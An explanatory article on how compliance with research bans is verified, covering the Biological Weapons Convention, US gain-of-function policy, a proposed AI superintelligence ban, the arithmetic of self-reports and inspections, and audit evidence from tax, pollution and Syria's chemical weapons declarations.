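# Verifying Compliance with Bans on Research: Inspection and Self-Report, from Arms Control to AI Training

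## Research bans and the difficulty of checking them

A research ban is a rule in a treaty, law or grant condition that forbids investigating or developing something because the results could cause harm. Governments have adopted such bans for biological weapons and, more recently, for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Some legislators now want one for artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human abilities. A laboratory's own staff know best whether it complies, and a government or company accused of a violation usually denies it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies, without relying only on that party's word.

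### What the bans forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited only the use of such weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article I of the BWC covers the stages before use. In the treaty text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, each member undertakes "never in any circumstance to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two categories of items. The first is microbes, other biological agents and toxins, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second is weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

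"Research" is not among those verbs, so a state does not violate the treaty merely by studying how anthrax spores survive in air. It violates Article I once the work amounts to developing an agent or a weapon without a peaceful justification, but the article does not define where research ends and development begins. It also does not list forbidden organisms or set permitted quantities. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion. It covers agents that nobody could make in 1972, but it also means that the same material can be lawful in one building and prohibited in another, depending on its purpose.

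Some bans apply only to research that a government funds. On 20 July 2026 the United States barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent more dangerous properties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, changing the hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatment and rebuilding an extinct one. The prohibition covers work that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, called it the first explicit prohibition of such work. The policy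 does not ban privately funded experiments, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping them all would take a new statute.

A ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work, is still a proposal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their definition at launch, given in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. It has a poor chance of passing Congress, according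 to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Researchers have separately drafted an international agreement that would cap the computing used to build new AI systems and restrict some research outright.

The bill restricts research most directly through a list of six "precursor" traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Del Schlangen, who quotes the list in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that the bill would outlaw systems leading companies already have, since its sponsors say today's models have this ability. That is an objection to the policy, but an inspector would also have trouble applying the wording. METR, a non-profit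 that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

These rules would therefore require a checker to establish quite different things, none of them an object that can be counted. Under the BWC, the deciding fact is often a purpose. Under the American funding policy, it can be a forecast, since an experiment may break the rule by risking a harm that never happens. Under the precursor clause, it is what a system can do, regardless of what its makers intended.

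### Why research is harder to check than a stockpile

Much of arms control developed around physical objects. Missiles and tonnes of nerve agent take up room and last for years, and two inspectors who count them separately should reach the same number. Nuclear inspectors also keep a material balance by adding up the uranium or plutonium that entered a plant, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what is there. This method does not work for biological agents. They exist in nature and reproduce, as Filippa Lentzos of King's College London explains in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A freezer whose contents match the ledger exactly proves little, because a technician can regrow a culture from an amount too small for anyone to miss.

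Research can also be done on a small scale. Lentzos counts about 25 states thought to have had an offensive biological weapons programme at some time in the past century. Most of the programmes were apparently short and unsophisticated, and outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended. The exceptions were the United States and the Soviet Union, whose field trials, factories and troop training left far more to find. Compliance is therefore hardest to check in the early stages, where a research ban is meant to take effect. In *Verifying the BWC* (2023), James Revill, also of the UN institute, cites a count of 51 working laboratories at the highest level of biological containment, about half of them smaller than a tennis court. Below that level there are many more, including at least 63 do-it-yourself biology laboratories.

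Research bans are also hard to check because findings outlast the materials used to produce them. A state that destroys a weapons stockpile has to build another before it can use one. But if a team learns how to make a virus resist a vaccine and then sterilises every sample, the finding survives in notes, files and the team's memory. An inspector who arrives a month later may see only a clean room and an orderly freezer.

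Inspectors can seldom tell from equipment whether research is prohibited, because most of it is dual use, with both permitted and prohibited purposes. Revill quotes the Dutch delegation to the BWC, which remarked in 1992 that nobody was naive enough to expect a building with a notice board announcing a centre for biological weapons. Legitimate defensive work makes the judgement harder, since a team that wants to know whether a vaccine still protects against an altered strain may have to make the strain. In her UNIDIR paper, Lentzos describes a growing "grey zone" between legitimate defence and prohibited offence, where governments differ most over which is which. More data about an experiment may not resolve such a dispute, because two governments may agree on every fact about the experiment and disagree only about its intent.

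The British government, which wrote the first draft of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), told negotiators in 1968 that verification in the usual disarmament sense was impossible. The treaty does not contain the word "verification". Members must pass national laws and consult one another about suspicions, and they may complain to the UN Security Council. A British paper of 2019 still described compliance as more a matter of "transparency, insight and candour" than of counting fermenters.

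Other experts have been less pessimistic. In the early 1990s a group of government specialists examined 21 possible measures, from surveying publications to interviewing staff on site, and concluded that some of them in combination could strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a protocol that would have created an inspectorate collapsed in 2001. In 2022 the members agreed to take up verification again, in a working group that would run from 2023 to 2026. "Impossible" therefore probably overstates the British case, but inspectors in biology cannot use the kind of arithmetic that nuclear inspectors rely on, so they would have much less confidence in their findings.

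AI research has the same problems, with the large exception of its hardware. Developers build the most capable models in data centres that hold thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed to do many simple calculations in parallel. Training creates or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. The work in both is counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. A US Senate bill of 2025, S. 2938, sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

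Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. No one could conceal 29,000 of them in a room the size of a tennis court, for example. That is a large part of why the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check. It judges that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to satisfy an outsider. But AI chips are also dual use, since the same chips can do training and inference, for permitted and prohibited ends. Plenty of research also needs very few chips, such as testing a new training method on a small model.

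### From declaration to inspection

A working regime usually starts from the self-report. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or does. In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation's own reports against its records or fresh measurements. In an inspection, people who do not answer to the inspected party examine a site and its records, materials and staff. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used without the other side's cooperation.

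In nuclear safeguards, inspection follows self-report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear sites and the material at each. The agency's staff compare the declaration with the plant operator's accounts, then visit the plant to count and weigh the material and take samples. If the accounts list 500 kilograms but inspectors measure only 480, and measuring error would not explain the difference, the agency can ask about the other 20 kilograms.

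These checks cover only the sites a state has declared. An undeclared site is one where relevant work goes on but which is missing from the declaration, and inspectors cannot audit its records or ask to visit it until somebody learns that it exists. National technical means, such as satellite photography, can help reveal these sites. A photograph of an unexplained building can lead to a question and then a request for a visit. The state's explanation is itself a new declaration, with details that inspectors can test.

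Such a regime costs money. Revill puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at $164.3 million. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had $32.4 million for verification and inspection in 2023, which paid for 162 inspections of chemical facilities among other work. The BWC's four-person support unit and the treaty's meetings together cost about $2.1 million that year. BWC members file yearly reporting forms, but the treaty has no inspectorate to check them.

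The American policy on gain-of-function research requires self-report but sets up no programme of laboratory inspections. Before applying for money, the scientist who leads a project must decide whether the planned work meets the policy's definition, and attest to the answer in writing. The institution certifies the application and the funding agency reviews it. Each year, an independent review body may then audit, at random, up to 25 per cent of the attestations that work falls outside the definition. A deliberately false one can cost the offender federal research money for up to five years. Without inspections, the auditors will presumably work mostly from paper. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their implementing guidance, and it is still unclear how thoroughly anyone will check the attestations.

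Most of the sequence is missing in AI. The European Union, the United States and China have introduced some form of reporting by developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verification regime can wrongly clear a violator or wrongly condemn a party that complied. When it clears a violator, the banned research continues with an official finding of compliance, and the parties that kept to the ban are worse off than if they had never trusted it. Condemning a compliant party punishes people who did nothing wrong and teaches everyone else that admitting inspectors is dangerous.

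The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that a test wrongly flags as violations. When violations are rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more innocent parties than guilty ones. If 10 of 1,000 laboratories are cheating, a test that catches nine cheats in ten and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will flag nine cheats and about 50 of the 990 honest laboratories. More than four in five of the accused are then innocent, and the test still misses one cheat. A stricter standard of proof would flag fewer honest laboratories but miss more cheats, and a looser one would do the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

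Audits also miss false attestations because they cover only a sample. Even if the American review body audits the full 25 per cent and its auditors never make a mistake, a single false attestation has a 75 per cent chance of going unaudited. A scientist who files one in each of three years still has about a 42 per cent chance that none is audited. The risk of an audit may be enough to deter someone with a career to lose, but it is much less likely to deter a government that wants a weapon.

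How much of each kind of error to accept is a political choice, and with research, governments usually have to make it on thin evidence. Revill expects that proof of a BWC violation will often fall far short of "beyond reasonable doubt", and that governments will have to weigh it alongside their own intelligence. More intrusive checks would improve the evidence but would also expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the ban.

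Running the checks in sequence eases the problem somewhat. Suppose inspectors visit only the roughly 59 laboratories flagged by the first test, and the visits have the same error rates as the test. About eight cheating laboratories and two or three honest ones remain under suspicion, a far better list to act on. This calculation assumes that the two checks err for unrelated reasons, but both may well flag an honest laboratory that is secretive and has odd habits.

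## What a declaration or a denial can establish

Governments deny accusations of secret weapons research whether or not they are guilty, so a denial is almost no evidence of whether the research took place. A declaration can also be false, but it contains details that others can check later, and whoever signs a false one can be punished by law.

### Denials and accusations as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a suspected violation it reads:

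*odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the party is violating ÷ chance of the evidence if it is complying)*

Suppose, for illustration, that an accused state has a 20 per cent chance of violating a ban, or odds of 1 to 4. Among 100 such states, 20 would be violating the ban and 80 complying. If all 100 deny a violation, the likelihood ratio is 1 because violators and compliers are equally likely to issue a denial, and the estimate for each state stays at 20 per cent. A denial from a head of state doesn't change the estimate either, if violators can arrange one too.

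Now suppose inspectors visit all 100 states, using methods that catch 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flag 5 per cent of compliers. They flag 16 of the 20 violators and 4 of the 80 compliers, so a flagged state has an 80 per cent chance of being guilty. Four of the 80 states they don't flag are also violators, so the chance that an unflagged state is guilty falls to 5 per cent.

A denial can be weak evidence of compliance. If one violator in a group of 20 violators and 80 compliers would confess when asked, 19 violators and 80 compliers would issue denials. The estimated probability that a party is a violator would then fall from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent after it issued a denial. A confession is close to conclusive evidence of a violation, because a complier has almost no reason to make one.

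The same arithmetic applies to accusations. On 9 April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused NATO, and the United States in particular, of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention through more than 300 medical laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. He produced no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). A rival has reasons to make such a charge whether or not it is true. If it would accuse 90 per cent of violators and 60 per cent of compliers, its accusation raises the estimated probability of a violation only from 20 to about 27 per cent. If it would accuse everyone, its accusation does not change the estimate. An accusation counts for more when the accuser stands to lose something by being wrong, or names a building and a date that other governments can investigate.

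| Evidence | Chance if violating | Chance if complying | Estimate afterwards (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Accusation from a rival that accuses freely | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Inspection flags a violation | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Inspection finds nothing | 20% | 95% | 5% |

### What a declaration adds

Nobody can check a general statement such as "we do no prohibited research". A declaration might instead state that an institute has 200 square metres of high-containment laboratory and 40 staff, that it works on three named agents, and that no other site in the country does such work. A satellite photograph of a new wing, a published paper on a fourth agent or a former employee's account could contradict that. A government that lies in a declaration also has to keep the lie consistent with last year's declaration, customs and payroll records, and whatever foreign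 intelligence services already know.

Where a rule obliges parties to declare every relevant site, hiding one is itself a breach. This helps most with bans that depend on the purpose of the research, such as the BWC. An inspector who finds an undeclared laboratory may never be able to prove what the work was for, but has to show only that the laboratory existed and was not declared. Some omissions will be clerical mistakes, so a sensible regime lets parties correct their declarations before it treats an omission as concealment.

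A declaration can also make a named person accountable. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each financial report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was wilful. The requirement makes it harder for executives to claim that someone else was responsible for the accounts, and gives them a strong reason to question subordinates before certifying a report.

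A penalty of this kind can give a signature some value as evidence. Suppose it deters half of the 20 violators from signing, while all 80 compliers sign. The estimated chance that a signatory is a violator falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and investigators know to look at those who refused. The penalty has to be credible, though, and prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

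Signed attestations suit rules for people whom a court or a funding agency can punish for lying, which is why the American policy on gain-of-function research relies on them. An official who runs a secret weapons programme on government orders has much less to fear from signing a false form.

### Why self-report needs a real chance of detection

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), worked out what an authority gains by letting offenders report themselves. If a factory that spills chemicals faces a $1,000 fine and the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the owner will pay $100 on average. If the regulator charges factories that report themselves slightly less than $100, an owner who cares only about the average cost will report. Spilling still costs almost as much as before, so the fine deters about as well.

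The regulator saves effort because it does not have to catch offenders who report themselves. Suppose it investigates 100 of every 1,000 factories. If 200 report themselves, it can keep the risk of investigation at 10 per cent for the other 800 by investigating only 80. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting also benefits offenders who dislike risk, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger fine.

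All of this depends on the 10 per cent chance of detection. If the regulator cuts its staff until that chance is 1 per cent, silence costs the owner $10 on average, and nobody will pay nearly $100 to confess. Self-report lets an authority inspect less, but it fails if the authority stops inspecting.

The argument applies only partly to research bans. A factory pays its fine and stays in business, but a state that admits to a weapons programme will probably lose the programme, and no reduction in the penalty makes up for that. The argument fits a university laboratory better. A scientist who realises halfway through a project that an experiment has crossed into banned research may well report it if the penalty for reporting is mild, the penalty for concealment is severe, and an audit is a real possibility.

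### The Biological Weapons Convention's yearly forms

The BWC relies on self-report more than any other major arms treaty, and it has no inspectors to check the reports. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures (CBMs), to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, lists what governments report on the CBM forms: their research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, vaccine plants, any past offensive or defensive programmes, and how they encourage scientists to publish. The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Members last revised them substantially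 in 1991.

Members originally described the forms as "politically binding", but they still disagree about whether that phrase obliges them to file or only encourages them to, according to Shearer and colleagues in *BWC confidence building measures*. No more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. The number rose to 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60 per cent of the membership. By 12 September 2025, 108 had filed for that year, and the secretariat expected a new record.

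Daniel Feakes, who heads the secretariat, gave delegates a fuller account in August 2025, recorded in the United Nations transcript *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, and about 63 states had filed in each of the past six years. Much of the improvement followed training that the secretariat ran with donated money, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the donations stopped.

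A count of returns overstates how much governments have disclosed, because those filing for the first time may begin with only the forms for which they have information. Officials also told the secretariat that they often have no legal power to demand data from laboratories or other ministries. In a survey of about 60 national officials, 42 per cent had worked on the forms for only one or two years, and nearly half said they needed guidance or significant help to complete them. A gap in a return is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since the ministry may simply be understaffed. A complete return also proves little, because the Soviet Union filed from the first year, 1987, while running a secret offensive programme.

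Outsiders can check only a minority of the returns. Of the 102 that had arrived by mid-August 2025, governments had restricted 65 per cent to other member states and published 35 per cent, so anyone outside government could read current returns from about 36 of the 189 members. Governments can read all of them, but in the same survey only 7 per cent of officials, or about four people, said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. The online platform had registered users from 126 member states, so the other 63 had nobody signed up to read the restricted returns there.

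No one is responsible for reading the forms on the members' behalf. The secretariat collects, counts and distributes them, but Shearer and colleagues point out that the treaty provides no formal capacity to summarise or synthesise the contents. Feakes told delegates that the forms were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". By "declarations" he presumably meant the kind that other treaties require and inspectors then check.

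The forms still have some use. In *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of conference reports for CBW Events, the independent analyst Richard Guthrie notes that filling them in makes a government find out what is going on in its own laboratories and gets ministries to talk to each other when they otherwise would not. He also describes the dilemma that holds up reform. Shorter forms would attract more returns with less information in each, and longer forms would probably do the opposite.

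Several governments would like to build on the existing forms. At the August 2025 session, Switzerland suggested turning some of them into legally binding declarations, and Panama suggested using the forms as leads for inspections. Russia, which has long complained about American military laboratories abroad, proposed a new form on military medical and biological work that members carry out in other countries. Medvedev's charge about 300 laboratories would be easier to examine if governments had to list such sites. But a list would not settle it, because Russia could call the list incomplete and nobody would have the authority to inspect.

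### The protocol that failed in 2001

The members came close to giving somebody that authority. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their defence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants to a new international organisation. The organisation's staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated suspected violations at other sites too.

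On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft protocol, even if it were revised. Mahley argued that inspection methods borrowed from other treaties do not work in biology, so the protocol would neither catch nor deter a determined violator. Supporters replied that routine visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive and would give inspectors an established way to follow up a suspicion, even though no one expected the visits to catch every violator.

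To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a visit catches only 20 per cent of violations and still wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliers. If the chance of violation is again 20 per cent before the visit, a clean result lowers it only to about 17 per cent. Governments that took a clean result as proof of compliance would be badly misled, as Washington feared. But a flagged site would have a 50 per cent chance of being in violation, which is ample reason to investigate further.

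Mahley also objected that visits would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. Supporters pointed out that the draft let the host restrict what visitors saw, and that chemical companies already admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States also worried that other countries would use the protocol to attack Western governments' controls on exporting sensitive equipment to suspected proliferators. Supporters answered that the text left export decisions with national governments.

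The objection about secrecy soon had a concrete example. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had used commercially available equipment to assemble a small plant capable of producing germs, to see how easily terrorists could do it. Officials described the projects as defensive. The United States had not mentioned them in its yearly CBM forms, and some officials told the newspaper that it had rejected the protocol partly to keep such work secret. An inspector who came across either project without warning would have had good grounds for suspicion. A prior declaration would have helped the United States defend itself against that suspicion, but it would also have revealed to potential enemies what the country was studying.

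The members take decisions by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block agreement. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. CBW Events (2025) notes that several delegations had wanted to keep negotiating and could have done so without the consensus rule.

### The Working Group, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 members' conference gave the Working Group 60 days of meetings over four years. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics, which also include scientific advice and help for poorer countries. Since the group must adopt its report by consensus, a government that cares mainly about trade in biotechnology can hold up wording on inspection until it gets what it wants.

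On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no technical details. Software could plausibly read the returns that officials neglect. A language model could compare each of the more than 2,300 returns in the secretariat's archive with earlier years' returns, scientific publications and purchasing records, and list the contradictions for a human analyst.

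Such a system could find inconsistencies only in forms that had been filed, and thirty-five members had never filed one. Open sources would fill some of the gap, but Iran had argued a month earlier that the secretariat should not draw on them when it compiles information about the forms. The system would also offer no special insight into what a laboratory intends to do with a microbe. An accused government would want to know who had built the system and how it had reached its result. If the government could not examine the reasoning, it would have grounds to treat the result as one more accusation from a rival.

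The negotiations went slowly. The treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, planned for three days, ended on the first day. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke about the breakdown, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events (2025).

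Members of the Working Group had agreed by its February 2026 session that the treaty's next Review Conference, in 2027, should set up another group to work on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what that group should discuss. The United States wanted to confine verification to Article I and the duty in Article II to destroy existing weapons, according to Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). Many delegations objected that other articles also contain prohibitions, and some wanted verification to extend to Article X, on peaceful cooperation. Governments also disagree about legal force. Some hold that only binding measures can verify anything, while others would accept a binding core supplemented by voluntary measures.

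Members moved closer to agreement at the August 2026 session. By its end they had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). American delegates had raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. On the last day, a Dutch facilitator drew on the wording of Article I to propose a compromise on the topics that verification talks might cover, and members have now agreed on almost all of the sub-paragraphs on those topics.

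The percentage overstates the progress, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. On the session's opening day, several delegations also declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The remaining text includes some of the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

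The Working Group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the Review Conference can create the new group in 2027, and governments can begin to discuss what verification would involve. The draft would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

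## What audits find that self-reports miss

Nobody knows how accurate the BWC's yearly returns are, because nobody has compared them with what the laboratories contain. In a few other fields, investigators have collected the same facts twice, once from the party that had to report them and once independently. The two best comparisons come from tax and factory pollution, where researchers could choose at random whom to audit and then count the false reports. Weapons programmes and virus laboratories offer only single cases, with less precise numbers, but these cases are closer to that of a banned activity somebody wants to hide.

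### Income that someone else also reports

Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax agency, which fills in a return and sends it to the taxpayer to correct. Other income, such as a plumber's earnings from private customers, reaches the agency only if the taxpayer adds it. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used this difference to measure how much income people hide when nobody else reports it. The agency thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest.

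The auditors found that Danish taxpayers had concealed about 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported and roughly 40 per cent of the income that only the taxpayer could report. Third parties report about 95 per cent of all Danish income, so taxpayers concealed only about 2 per cent overall. On these figures, the roughly 5 per cent of income that only taxpayers could report accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

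People probably report their salaries honestly and hide sideline income because they know which figures the agency can already see. Temperament is a less likely explanation, since many people have both kinds of income. The experiment's second stage also suggests that people respond to what the agency can see. A year later, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance. Self-reported income rose, and it rose more among those told an audit was certain. Income that third parties reported didn't change, presumably because there was so little left to reveal.

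The 40 per cent figure is probably too low, since even a thorough auditor will miss cash that left no trace. Third-party reporting also fails when the third party joins in the lie, as when an employer pays wages in cash and records nothing. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argued in a separate theoretical paper that such collusion is hard to sustain in a large firm, because any one of the many employees can expose it.

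Research also leaves records with suppliers. A DNA supplier's accounts show which laboratories ordered synthetic DNA, and a cloud provider's accounts show which companies rented its computers. An inspector who can read those accounts can check a self-report against them, roughly as the Danish tax agency can check a declared salary against the employer's report. But a government that owns the suppliers can falsify both sets of records.

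### When the audited party pays the auditor

Many industries rely on private auditors instead of third-party records, and the company under audit usually picks and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order required this arrangement for highly polluting factories. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper. Auditors must renew their certificate every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

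*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. Taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. At the other plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these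 back-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants that were still under the ordinary system, without warning the plants' auditors. The clearest results are for dust from boiler chimneys, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Share of dust readings | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
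|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Ordinary system, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system, between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks showed that auditors had made up readings just inside the limit. A cluster there could have been real if plants cleaned up only as much as the law demanded, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met. But the back-checks would then have shown the same cluster, and they found readings scattered widely on both sides of the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very clean chimneys than the engineers found, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring and documenting a very low one. Clean plants therefore got fictitious readings too, and the regulator could not tell which plants they were.

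Across all the pollutants measured, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about 80 per cent, though the table shows that auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so it is unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. In response to the reforms, the plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones, which faced the heaviest penalties.

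The experiment tested central payment, random assignment, back-checks and bonuses as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. An auditor who needs the plant's business next year still profits from a reputation for leniency, even if someone re-checks a few readings. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part of the package should not expect the same result.

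Both systems shared two weaknesses. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters or run its boiler gently for the day. In any given year, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit report, and the reforms did not noticeably change that share.

Back-checks work better for factories than for laboratories. A factory pollutes every day, so an engineer who arrives ten days after the auditor can measure roughly the same pollution. An experiment with a virus may be over by then.

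### A declaration that matched everything it listed

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,100 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, May 2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals taken out of Syria in 2014 have been destroyed, along with all 27 declared production facilities. An auditor who checked only the declared items would have found nothing wrong.

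In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to assess whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. Over the years the team listed 26 unresolved issues, some of which came from laboratory results. In a 2024 report to the UN, the OPCW raised serious concerns about unexpected chemicals in samples the team had collected at two declared sites between 2020 and 2023. The team asked the Syrian government for a scientifically plausible explanation.

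Bashar al-Assad's government maintained that it was cooperating, but it controlled who entered the country. In 2021 it refused a visa to one of the team's experts, and the OPCW declined to send the others without that person, according to the UN's *Syria’s Declaration of Compliance Still Not in Accordance with Chemical Weapons Convention*. At the same Security Council meeting, Russia called the OPCW a politicised instrument that Western states used against governments they disliked.

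Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. By late May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts several times. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. At least four of the locations visited may be sites Syria should have declared. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved.

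The biggest find came that month, when a team visiting undeclared sites in Syria's coastal and central regions discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. The rockets included the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that in June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs.

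As of 24 May 2026, 7 of the 26 issues had been settled and 19 remained open, which the OPCW said involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. That count predates the June amendment, and the search has continued. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

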